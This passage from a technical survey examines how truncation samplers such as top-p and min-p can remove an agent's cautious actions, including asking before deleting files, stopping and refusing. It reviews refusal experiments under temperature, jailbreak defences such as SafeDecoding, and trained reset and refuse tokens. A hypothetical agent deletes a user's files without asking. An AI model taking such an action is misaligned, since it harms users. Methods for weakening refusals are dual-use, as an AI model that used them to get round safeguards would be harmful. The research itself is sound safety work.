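| Top-p 0.2, end token always kept | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% |

Truncation sampling caused very little endless text, even at p = 0.2, which is far stricter than the usual 0.9 or 0.95. The 0.13 percent rate also has a standard deviation of 0.15 between training runs. The large effects came from greedy decoding, which produced endless text 38 percent of the time in a small version of GPT-2 with a limit of 500 tokens. Chen and Wang imposed repetition loops on newer models and found that top-p 0.9 can also remove every way out of a loop, but only once the loop is well established.

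### Protecting stopping, asking and refusing

Welleck and colleagues fix this by adding the end token to the allowed set at every step. This keeps the combination of model and sampler consistent, because the sampler then gives the end token at least the probability that the model gave it. Stopping may still take a long time if ξ is tiny, and they attribute the few long texts that remained to their 1,500-token limit. They also tried changing the model so that the end token's probability rises with every token. This eliminated GPT-2's endless greedy texts but made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3 (lower is better).

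A truncation rule that keeps the end token also allows accidental stops. If that token has a stray probability of 0.0001 at each position, a run of 4,000 tokens ends too early about a third of the time.

The same idea extends to an action of several tokens. Suppose a question to the user has the wording w₁, w₂, …, wₘ. If the sampler keeps each of these tokens when its turn comes, the question's probability is

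∏ P(wᵢ)/Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the total probability of the allowed set at step i. No Zᵢ exceeds one, so this is at least the probability that the model itself gave the question in that context.

A sampler that protects only the opening token of a question can still remove the question. Suppose it always allows "Before", but after that word the model goes on to list the files with probability 0.97 and to ask with probability 0.03. Top-p 0.95 then removes the question at the next token. To prevent this, the sampler would need a list of wordings and would have to keep every token that continues one of them. Any such list will miss some ways of asking. It will also contain common words such as "I", and allowing these at every position would bring part of the tail back into unrelated sentences.

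An agent can largely avoid this by asking through a tool call in a fixed format, because the sampler then needs to protect only the tool's name, and only where a tool name belongs. In the file-deletion example, an agent using top-p 0.95 with the question protected would delete in 89.3 percent of draws, list the files in 8.1 percent and ask in 2.5 percent.

Protecting the question is still a weaker guarantee than the one for stopping. The text will be finite whenever the model stops, but a question about deleting files has to come before the deletion. Protection only keeps the question's probability from falling below the 2.5 percent the model gave it, which may be far too low.

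Rescaling after every token also affects longer actions. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares this usual method, which it calls local, with a global method that removes the same texts but rescales the probabilities of whole texts once. According to the paper, the local method distorts the distribution beyond the effect of removing those texts.

For an agent, the distortion can favor the cautious action. Suppose a deletion command starts with a probability of 90 percent and a question with 10 percent, both are 20 tokens long, and the cutoff keeps both opening tokens. At each token, the cutoff discards 0.1 percent of the probability for the command, which has a fixed format, and 5 percent for the question, which can be worded freely. Local rescaling leaves the question at 10 percent. Global rescaling would lower it to about 4 percent, because the cutoff removes a much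 larger share of the question's probability than of the command's.

### The argument that the tail is smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues base their defense of truncation on the mixture of true text and smoothing described earlier, which they write as

P(x) = λP*(x) + (1 − λ)Q(x),

where P* is the true distribution of text, Q is the nearly uniform smoothing distribution and λ is close to one. The training penalty that the smoothing limits is −log P(x), which grows without limit as P(x) approaches zero.

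To show why a draw from Q can do so much damage, they used a much older kind of model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting phrases. When smoothed with a uniform distribution, the model wrote sensible text until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The resulting phrase was also missing from its counts, so it could then sample only from the uniform distribution, and it produced nonsense from there. An agent that draws a meaningless token may likewise enter a situation its training never covered, although modern models generalize far better than phrase counts.

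The mixture also puts a ceiling on the noise. A token that never follows the context in true text gets all of its probability from Q, which gives it at most

(1 − λ)(1 + δ)/|V|,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and δ measures how uneven Q is. Hewitt and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a possible lower limit for λ. With δ = 0.5 and 50,000 tokens, the ceiling is 0.000006.

All five actions in the file-deletion example have probabilities far above that ceiling. Under this model of error, asking (0.025) and deleting the wider folder (0.005) both belong to the true distribution. Min-p at 0.05 removes both because its floor in this example is 0.044, more than 7,000 times the ceiling, so the smoothing argument can't justify removing either action. The argument supports very low floors, which don't protect against harmful actions that occur in real text.

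The authors' measure of a cutoff's quality has the same limits. They add up two costs:

β₁ × (true probability that the rule discards) + β₂ × (probability that the rule leaves on tokens outside the true distribution).

If the model's probabilities in the example are the true ones, removing the question counts as a loss of 0.025β₁ and removing the wider deletion counts as a loss of 0.005β₁. Removing the wider deletion therefore counts as a small loss even though it prevents an accident. The loss from removing the question is five times as large because asking is five times as common, whether or not the question would have saved the only copy of a file.

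Hewitt and colleagues show that an idealized form of eta sampling, with the right constants, discards as little true text as possible while admitting no false tokens. They can't guarantee that it keeps every true token, because a true token's probability may be arbitrarily small, so any cutoff might remove one. The part of the rule that depends on entropy also assumes that the model estimates spread-out distributions more accurately, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. An agent's probabilities may be spread out because many actions are reasonable, or because the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

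### What a probability floor can guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues dropped the assumption of uniform smoothing. They assume only that the model never underrates a token too badly: its probability P(x) is always at least exp(−δ) times the true probability P*(x). Here δ is the largest underestimate on the logarithmic scale. Adding up this inequality over all tokens except x gives

1 − P(x) ≥ exp(−δ)(1 − P*(x)).

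If x never occurs in true text, P*(x) is zero and P(x) can be at most 1 − exp(−δ), because a model that can't underestimate the probability of true tokens by much has little probability left for false ones. A floor at 1 − exp(−δ) therefore removes every false token.

This guarantee often requires a very high floor. If the model may give a token as little as half of its true probability, the floor must be 0.5. A floor of 0.05 is guaranteed to work only if the model gives every token at least 95 percent of its true probability, and the floor of 0.0009 that Hewitt and colleagues used needs 99.91 percent. Real models surely fall short of that for some tokens, so although the theorem shows how a floor can work, its guarantee doesn't cover the settings people use.

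The problem gets worse when the model underestimates the probability of cautious actions. Suppose asking should have a probability of 0.05 and the model gives it 0.025. The worst underestimate is then at least a factor of two, so the guaranteed floor is at least 0.5. At that floor, immediate deletion is the only action left in the example. The proof is still correct because it shows only that the remaining continuations are true ones, and any number of true continuations can be removed.

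Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that no floor can keep a good token while removing a more probable bad one. They found a way around this for one source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector by a matrix W. The vector usually has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the model can produce only some of the possible distributions. When the true distribution isn't among them, the model produces the closest one it can, and W determines which errors can occur together.

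They prove that, if training has found this closest distribution, the true distribution P* satisfies WᵀP* = WᵀP. Their basis-aware sampling looks for a distribution that satisfies the same equation, gives token x zero probability and stays within the limit on underestimates. If no such distribution exists, x must be a true token.

The paper's toy example has three tokens, a one-column W with entries 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and model probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. A token's true probability can be up to 1.9 times the model's. The distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) meets every condition, so the first token's true probability may be zero. No permitted distribution gives zero to the second or third token. The method therefore rejects the first token, which has a model probability of 0.33, but keeps the third, which has 0.17. An ordinary probability threshold with the same guarantee would be 0.47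 and would keep only the second token.

In a pilot study with GPT-2, human judges preferred text from the new method in 43 percent of comparisons and text from eta sampling in 38 percent. At a stricter setting, the figures were 48 and 47 percent. The new method added about a tenth of a second per token, and one version accepted no tokens after some openings.

In the version of the file-deletion example where the question and the wider deletion swap probabilities, a basis-aware rule could in principle keep the question and remove the wider deletion, but only if the wider deletion's probability came from the bottleneck. If people really do type such commands, the method would provide no grounds for removing it. Finlayson and colleagues also note that it isn't entirely clear what the "true" distribution of language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. Internet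 text is a poor guide to when a particular user would want an agent to ask first.

### Top-k as the solution to an optimization problem

Another line of work asks which objective a truncation rule maximizes. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, look for a distribution that stays close to the model's but uses few tokens. They minimize

Div(P′, P) + λ · (number of tokens with non-zero probability in P′),

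where Div measures the distance between the two distributions and λ is now the price of keeping one more token. They prove that, for a broad family of distances, the best solution always keeps the most probable tokens. The cost also has a single valley as the number of tokens k increases, so a program can find the best k quickly.

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the solution is ordinary top-k with the usual rescaling. If the k most probable tokens have a total probability of Z, the quantity to minimize is −log Z + λk, where λ is the penalty for each token kept. Adding a token reduces this quantity when it raises log Z by more than λ. In the file-deletion example, listing raises log Z by 0.087, asking by 0.026, refusing by 0.010 and the wider deletion by 0.005. The question stays in when λ is 0.02 and drops out when λ is 0.03.

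Noarov and colleagues start from the common intuition that true next-token distributions have few non-zero entries, and they derive top-k from it by penalizing each token kept. The penalty is the same for every token, whatever the token leads to. Someone who doubts that the intuition holds for actions has no reason to accept the penalty.

Their other distance measures redistribute the discarded probability differently, and one divides it equally among the surviving tokens. If deleting and listing survive in the example, the probability of listing rises from 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.083 under ordinary rescaling. On school mathematics, their alternatives lost less accuracy than top-k at temperature 1.5, but the methods performed roughly equally at temperatures up to 1.0. A developer could therefore give the less likely surviving tokens more weight without admitting new ones, but this would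 not restore a question that the cutoff has already removed.

Two other papers treat truncation as a constraint separate from the objective. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) maximizes the expected logit plus an entropy bonus. Without an added constraint, the solution is the softmax distribution, which gives every token some probability. The solution is top-k sampling only if the problem also requires zero probability for all tokens outside the top k.

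Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, use the same approach and add a term for settings where a program draws K samples and picks one:

Σ w(x) [1 − (1 − q(x))^K],

where q(x) is the probability the sampler gives token x. The bracket is the chance of drawing x at least once, and w(x) is the importance of doing so. An agent's developer could in principle give a high weight to asking. Ji and colleagues derive the weights from the model's logits, however, and sum only over tokens that a support rule has already admitted. If top-p has removed the question, the new term can't bring it back.

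### A game against an unreliable model

Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, offer the most ambitious defense of truncation. They describe the choice of a token as a game between two players. The Strategist chooses the sampling probabilities q. Nature then chooses the true distribution p to make the result as bad as possible, but may move at most a probability of ε away from the model's distribution. The Strategist's payoff is

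Σ q(x) log p(x),

the average log-probability of the chosen token in true text.

If the model gives a token a probability of ε or less, Nature can reduce its true probability to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the Strategist must never choose that token, which makes ε a hard cutoff. Chen and colleagues prove that the best strategy may also remove more of the lowest-ranked tokens, and that rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities in the usual way is approximately optimal. They add that the logarithm is the only payoff for which this rescaling is approximately optimal.

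The exact solution removes much more than ordinary truncation. Of the two most probable tokens, the formula keeps the second only if its probability is above ε and within ε of the first's. Both can be true only if the second token is more than half as probable as the first. In the file-deletion example, listing has a probability of 0.08 and deletion 0.88, so the optimal strategy is to delete every time, for every ε the theorem allows. Chen and colleagues relaxed the limits on ε in their experiments and set it between 0.95 and 0.99, but at those values their basic rule would still leave only deletion in this example.

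This follows from the payoff. A player who wants likely text has no reason to choose an unlikely action unless Nature might make the likely one worse, and here Nature can't make it worse by enough to change the choice. The result also covers only one token at a time. The paper shows that solving the game for a whole text is impractical, and it defends the step-by-step strategy as the best worst-case choice for a player who can't look ahead. But the benefit of an agent's question usually comes several steps later, so a strategy that doesn't look ahead can miss it.

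Their experiments support cutting the tail when generating prose. They used MAUVE, a similarity score with a maximum of one, to compare generated web text with human text. With the smallest GPT-2, exact sampling scored 0.845, top-p 0.9 scored 0.923 and greedy decoding scored 0.016. With GPT-2 Large, exact sampling scored 0.931 and top-p 0.95 scored 0.954, so the benefit was smaller for the better model.

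### When the payoff is what the action achieves

A user judges an action by its consequences. Let D be the discarded mass, and let V(kept) and V(cut) be the average values of the actions that a cutoff keeps and discards, weighted by the model's probabilities. For a single decision, the gain from truncation is exactly

D × (V(kept) − V(cut)).

Truncation helps when the actions it discards are worse on average than the ones it keeps. None of the theorems above shows whether they are, because a token's probability under the true text distribution doesn't determine the value of the resulting action.

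Suppose deleting the files causes a loss of 1 if they were the only copy and 0 otherwise, deleting the wider folder always causes a loss of 2, and the other actions cause no loss. The actions that top-p 0.95 discards have an average loss of 0.25, and those it keeps have an average loss of 0.917 times the chance that the files were the only copy. Truncation is therefore better if that chance is below 27 percent. At 2 percent, it lowers the expected loss from 0.028 to 0.018. At 50 percent, it raises the expected loss slightly, from 0.450 to 0.458, because the agent rarely asks even without truncation and so gets little protection from asking.

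The loss is much greater when a system can draw many times and recognize a good result. Researchers study this with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well a model covers good responses by

C = E[π*(y)/π(y)],

where π(y) is the model's probability of response y, π*(y) is that of a better policy, and the average is over the better policy's responses. If the better policy always asks and the model asks with probability 0.025, C is 40. If a cutoff removes the question, C is infinite.

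Huang and colleagues prove that weak coverage limits every method that selects among a model's responses with an imperfect reward model. In the worst case, the shortfall in reward is at least ¼√(C × MSE), where MSE is the reward model's mean squared error. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) relates the number of samples needed to how often the model produces an optimal response. In these theorems a good response is one with high reward, so the best action counts as good even if the model rarely produces it.

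The same theory also gives a reason to cut the tail. Reward models mistakenly give high scores to some unlikely, bad responses. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include such a response. If a checker wrongly accepts 0.5 percent of an agent's attempts, a hundred attempts will include at least one of these 39 percent of the time. A cutoff that removed those attempts would help, provided it didn't also remove the correct solution.

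Some newer rules take results into account. The rule in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) can adjust the number of allowed tokens in response to task reward and other factors, but the logits still appear to determine which tokens are allowed.

### How far a cutoff can change the outcome

One theorem applies to any payoff with fixed limits, including an agent's success rate. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, start from the fact that most rules keep an unbroken stretch from the top of the ranking. For any two such rules, one allowed set always contains the other. (Locally typical sampling is an exception. With a setting of 0.2, it left out the most probable token at 8.8 percent of the steps they logged.) At a single step, changing from one rule to the other can alter the probability of any outcome by at most

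1 − Z(narrow)/Z(wide),

where each Z is the total probability of that rule's allowed set. Exact sampling has a Z of one, so the largest possible effect of a cutoff on one decision is its discarded mass.

Over a whole run, the limit is the chance that two samplers, made to agree for as long as possible, eventually choose different tokens. It grows quickly with the length of the run. If a cutoff discards 1 percent of the probability at each step, the limit reaches 0.92 after 256 steps. For min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 on school mathematics, Khanbayov and Kurban calculated limits of 0.72 after 256 tokens and 0.945 after 1,024. The theorems alone therefore can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

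The measured differences in accuracy were small. Across eight pairs of settings with one model, the gap was never more than 2.4 percent of the calculated limit, or at most about 2.4 percentage points. Many different texts lead to the same correct answer, so two samplers can produce different solutions and still score alike. The tests did not include agents, and deleting a file is harder to recover from than taking a detour in a calculation.

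Small differences between samplers are also hard to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a gap of one percentage point takes roughly 15,000 to 24,000 problems if each sampler answers every problem once. Sharing random draws between the samplers reduces that number, usually by a factor of 1.3 to 3.8. In the file-deletion example, top-p 0.95 can change the probability of an outcome in one decision by at most 4 percentage points, so a benchmark with a few hundred agent tasks could easily miss the effect.

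## Experiments on refusals under different sampling settings

Refusing is one of the few cautious actions that researchers have counted across many thousands of sampled responses. Truncation makes a model refuse more reliably when refusal is the most probable response, because the cutoff mostly removes ways of complying, but it can remove the refusal when complying is more probable. Most experiments cover cases where refusal is the most probable response, and very few vary only the truncation rule.

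Suppose a model's next token determines whether it refuses or complies, and the model gives one option a probability of 0.96 and the other 0.04. The table shows how often the model refuses when the sampler applies temperature before truncation.

| Temperature and rule | Refusal has 0.96 | Refusal has 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact sampling or top-k 20 | 96% | 4% |
| 1, top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0 |
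| 2, no truncation | 83% | 17% |
| 2, top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2, top-p 0.8 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 or 2, top-nσ with n = 1, if σ = 2.2 | 100% | 0 |

The two columns add up to 100 percent in every row, because none of these rules treats a refusal differently from any other response. A higher temperature makes a favored refusal less likely and a rare one more likely. A cutoff that removes the less likely option makes a favored refusal more likely and eliminates a rare one.

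### When refusing is the favorite

Researchers already knew that decoding settings alone can weaken a model's refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much refusals weaken at high temperatures. They gave seven open models 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy response and then drew ten samples at each temperature of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used a vote of three classifier models to label each response as a refusal or not. The vote matched the majority of three human annotators on 45 of the 50 responses checked.

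When sampled at temperature 2.0, models still refused an average of 91.9 percent of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, with a range of 84.0 to 97.9 percent depending on the model and the set of prompts. At temperature 1.0, the range was 94.0 to 99.7 percent. More refusals appear to be lost when each prompt is sampled several times. The next table shows the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent response that didn't refuse. The last column shows the same share with the paper's proposed method.

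| Model | Truncation | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 | 2.0 with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
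| Gemma-4-12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | p-less | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The lost refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused greedily, 6.2 percent of its samples at temperature 2.0 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried that same risk, about 47 percent of prompts would produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, but the figure in the table is 25 percent, for a slightly wider set of prompts. Qwen2.5 apparently refuses reliably on most prompts but is almost as likely not to refuse as to refuse on some.

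These results don't show how much truncation contributed, because each model kept the same truncation setting throughout. Comparing the models doesn't help much either. Qwen2.5 had one of the strictest top-p values and the largest loss at temperature 1.0, but the models differ in training, and two of the Qwen models also used penalties on repeated words.

A clean comparison at temperature 2.0 would be difficult, as Llama's results show. When Llama ran with its default top-p of 0.9, a detector classed 70.5 percent of its responses as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 percent at 2.0. Howard and colleagues therefore switched it to p-less sampling, which removes every token whose probability is below the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. When only two tokens compete, this rule always removes the less probable one unless they are tied. Llama still lost about 8 percent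 of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding at temperature 2.0, so the losses must begin at positions where the high temperature has spread the probability over many tokens. A comparison at temperature 1.0 would avoid most of the gibberish and be closer to how people run agents.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on 1,033 unsafe prompts after training them on ordinary instructions and a modest amount of safety data. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 5.2 percent of prompts with greedy decoding and 14.4 percent with one sample at temperature 1.0. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 10.8 and 25.2 percent. Greedy decoding is the same as top-k with k = 1, so for these models the strictest possible cutoff prevented more than half of the unsafe responses. Whether a milder cutoff such as top-p 0.95 would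 prevent many of them depends on how improbable the first unsafe token usually is, which the comparison doesn't show.

### A greedy check before sampling

Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, uses greedy decoding to look for a refusal before it samples anything. It works as follows:

1. The model writes the start of a response greedily, one token at a time.
2. After each of the first three tokens, the program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. "I" is compatible with the list because it could become "I cannot help".
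3. If the text stops matching every opening, the program discards it and samples a response to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The program returns the greedy response if it stays compatible to the end, and otherwise goes back to sampling.

The list contains general phrases and openings learned separately for each model. A learned opening stays on the list only if at least 98 percent of the training responses that start with it are refusals.

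At temperature 2.0, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. At least 98.1 percent of the prompts that the model answered greedily still went to ordinary sampling. The check added only 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the median response time for those prompts because most checks end after a token or two.

Most of the remaining losses come from refusals with unusual openings. Of 715 greedy refusals that the check missed, 37 percent began by deflecting, for example by stating the assistant's purpose, and 26 percent began by objecting to the request. Another 25 percent refused outright in words that weren't on the list. A missed refusal isn't always lost, because the model often refuses again when it samples. The check missed 20 percent of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, but about four fifths of the samples in those cases were still refusals.

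This design protects refusals that the model favors, as a low top-p would, but without restricting every other response or removing refusals that are in the minority. If the model answers a prompt under greedy decoding, the chance of refusal stays the same as under the ordinary sampler. The method also preserves mistaken refusals. On harmless prompts, its answer rate was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than that of direct sampling.

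The tests used single prompts without tools, with the models' reasoning turned off. An agent would need a different check, because an agent that reasons first may begin with a neutral plan and decline several hundred tokens later, which a comparison of the first three tokens would miss.

### Refusals on prompts that greedy decoding answers

The same experiment gives indirect evidence about minority refusals. With greedy decoding, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest, a collection that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. With refusal-gated decoding at temperature 2.0, it refused 86.2 percent. The method can't gain refusals on prompts that the model already refused, so the extra 2.7 points must come from the 16.5 percent of prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding. At least 16 percent of the samples on those prompts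 were therefore refusals.

These refusals by Gemma-4-E2B survived truncation with top-p 0.95 and top-k 64, possibly because the temperature was high. In a simple choice between two tokens, an option with a probability of 16 percent at temperature 2.0 has less than 4 percent at temperature 1.0, where top-p 0.95 would delete it. The real refusal rates surely vary by prompt, with some far above the average and others near zero. Howard and colleagues published refusal rates only for temperature 2.0, so the predicted loss at 1.0 is untested.

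Similar refusals appeared on harmless prompts. In one collection, Gemma-4-E4B answered 71 percent of these prompts with greedy decoding but 68.5 percent with refusal-gated decoding, because some samples refused or became incoherent. Where only a minority of samples refused, removing the refusals would have improved the responses.

In an additional experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Howard and colleagues used a "soft" version of the check that acts directly on minority refusals. When the greedy token doesn't fit a refusal, the search continues as long as the tokens that do fit have a combined probability of at least 5 percent. The program then picks the likeliest of those tokens. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model refused or answered as it should at temperature 2.0.

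| Prompt collection | Standard check | Soft check at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 89.4% | 84.0% |

Following a refusal with a 5 percent share was worthwhile on one collection but reduced accuracy on two. This shows that many minority refusals are mistakes. It doesn't show that deleting such a refusal is better than keeping it, because the soft check makes the refusal much more likely, whereas exact sampling would leave it at 5 percent.

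*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured refusals without truncation. It tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between seeds for 5 to 12 percent of prompts at temperature zero and 13 to 24 percent at temperature one.

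Some of this variation doesn't come from sampling. Even greedy decoding often gave different texts for different seeds, as in the earlier runs of coding agents. The judge also sometimes gave identical texts different labels, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes that Larsen counted for Qwen2.5 at temperature zero. Many changes were between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of prompts with a change at any temperature fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

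Although refusals were less stable at higher temperatures, these models fully complied least often at temperature one, in 3.0 percent of responses. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to be useful. Zhang and colleagues' models became much less safe at the same temperature, perhaps partly because they had lighter safety training. In either case, a cutoff that brings sampling closer to greedy decoding would probably make refusals more consistent, but not always more frequent.

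Refusals were least stable where the right answer is unclear. Larsen found that 89 percent of prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, while none about self-harm were. In one example outside these groups, the model refused a request for harmful instructions 3 times in 20, partly complied 9 times and fully complied 8 times. Refusal was the least common response, so a cutoff might have removed it, but that depends on the probabilities of individual tokens, which Larsen didn't record.

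### How the wording of a refusal affects the cut

Token probabilities are easy to obtain from an open model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates the chance of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of the few tokens that usually begin one. For the small Gemma model it examined, refusals generally begin with "I". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of whole phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". Comparing either total before and after a cutoff would show how much of the probability of refusal the cutoff removes.

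The total probability of refusal isn't enough to predict how much of it truncation will remove. A threshold rule can remove a refusal whose probability is split among the first words "No", "I" and "It", just as it removed the cautious actions that could begin in many ways in the earlier examples.

Favored refusals tend to have uniform openings. Qwen2.5 refused 91 harmful prompts in one collection under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Its sampled refusals of harmful prompts varied more, and the share with a standard opening fell from 75.8 percent at temperature 1.0 to 51.1 percent at 2.0. If minority refusals are also this varied, a floor on each token's probability will remove them more easily than their total probability suggests, but the experiment didn't examine their wording separately.

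### Safety words with a high rank and a low probability

In *SafeDecoding*, a paper on defending models against manipulative prompts, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked at the first token of a model's response to prompts that had overcome its safety training. A compliant word such as "Sure" dominated, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the highest-ranked tokens.

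Top-k keeps any token that ranks high enough, but rules based on probability can still remove it. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.97, "I" has 0.012, "Sorry" has 0.008 and "As" has 0.003. Top-k with k = 10 keeps all four. Top-p at 0.95 keeps only "Sure", and so does min-p at 0.05, which sets a floor of 0.0485. Epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.0009 keeps all four.

SafeDecoding makes use of the rank. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model, which they call the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the first two tokens, the method takes the top k tokens of both models and increases k until at least five tokens appear in both lists. It then scores each shared token with

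P(x) + α(E(x) − P(x)),

where P is the original model's probability, E is the expert's and α is 3. If the expert gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.01, the score of "Sorry" becomes 1.78 and that of "Sure" falls to −1.91. The tiny original probability of "Sorry" hardly matters, as long as the token is on both lists. A sampler that applied top-p 0.95 first would leave SafeDecoding nothing to raise.

On six kinds of manipulative prompt, SafeDecoding reduced the share of responses from the model Vicuna that didn't refuse from between 40 and 100 percent to between 0 and 9 percent. Xu and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that change only a truncation setting, top-p, and count refusals. The defense weakened slightly as p increased, because the sampler again drew some of the harmful tokens that SafeDecoding had made less likely. Since SafeDecoding had already made refusal the most likely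 response, the results support the view that truncation protects against harmful responses when refusal is likely, but leave open whether it removes refusals when they are unlikely.

SafeDecoding's requirement that both models rank a token highly can also exclude safety-related tokens. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that this may happen if the original model gives those tokens a low probability, so it allows the top tokens of either model for queries that seem harmful. *Root Defence Strategies* (2024) has a classifier score the top-k candidates for harmfulness, which helps only if a safe candidate is among them. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) draws only the first token from a special safety distribution and uses greedy, top-p or top-k decoding for the rest. Like the rule that always keeps the end token, these methods can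 keep safety tokens that might be dropped based on probability alone.

Howard and colleagues tested the price of promoting refusals this way on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares SafeDecoding with their own method at temperature 2.0.

| Prompt collection | Harmful prompts refused, SafeDecoding | Harmful prompts refused, gated | Harmless prompts answered, SafeDecoding | Harmless prompts answered, gated |
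|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

On WildJailbreak, SafeDecoding raised correct refusals by almost 18 points but lowered correct answers by 21 points. The expert model came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, and this mismatch may have made the results worse. Xu and colleagues used matched models and found losses of only 1 to 5 percent on a test of general helpfulness, though that test doesn't focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous. These results suggest that a low-probability refusal is often the right response to a harmful prompt, but that raising the probability of all such refusals blocks many legitimate requests.

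### Tokens for refusing and for starting again

A developer can also train a model to signal a refusal with a single token. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, placed a refuse token before every refusal in the training data and a respond token before every other response. The trained model starts each response with one of these two tokens, and the probability of the refuse token estimates how likely it is that the model should refuse. The program emits the refuse token whenever that probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the user, instead of sampling the first token.

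Suppose the refuse token has a probability of 0.12 and the top token has 0.88. Exact sampling refuses 12 percent of the time, as does min-p at 0.1, which only removes tokens below 0.088. Top-p at 0.8 never refuses. A rule that refuses whenever the refuse token's probability exceeds 0.1 always refuses, so repeated runs of the same prompt agree. Jain and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama-3 model on 1,000 prompts it should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. Lowering the threshold increased both correct and mistaken refusals, so the user still has to choose how many mistaken refusals to accept in exchange for more correct ones.

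Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refuse tokens for different reasons, such as safety or missing information. Under an ordinary sampler, min-p at 0.05 would remove five tokens with a probability of 0.024 each, but would keep a single token with their combined probability of 0.12. One scheme they tried avoids this problem by adding up the five probabilities before applying the threshold.

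Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a special reset token when a response begins unsafely. The program then discards everything before the token and shows the user only what follows. This lowered the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that were unsafe from 5.2 to 1.5 percent under greedy decoding, and from 14.4 to 2.8 percent with one sample at temperature 1.0.

They then made the reset token less likely by subtracting a constant from its logit. Subtracting 20 divides the token's odds by almost 500 million, effectively removing it, and the model gave unsafe responses twice as often. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how much less safe a model would be if a cutoff removed a safety action. Subtracting 5, which divides the odds by 148, left safety at a similar level. If decoding was greedy, as in the paper's main tests, the reset token must usually have been more than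 148 times as likely as any other token at some point in an unsafe response. None of the usual cutoffs would remove a token that likely.

The model had this lead only because of its training. After the first stage, in which Llama-3-8B imitated examples of resetting, it reset in only 0.2 percent of responses to the safety prompts. After a second stage that rewarded useful resets, it reset in 49.9 percent. A model trained only on the first stage would depend much more on its sampler. If it gave the reset token a probability of 0.007 at each of 200 positions in an unsafe response, exact sampling would reset at least once 75 percent of the time. Greedy decoding would almost never reset, and min-p at 0.05 would remove the reset token wherever the most likely token had a probability above 0.14.

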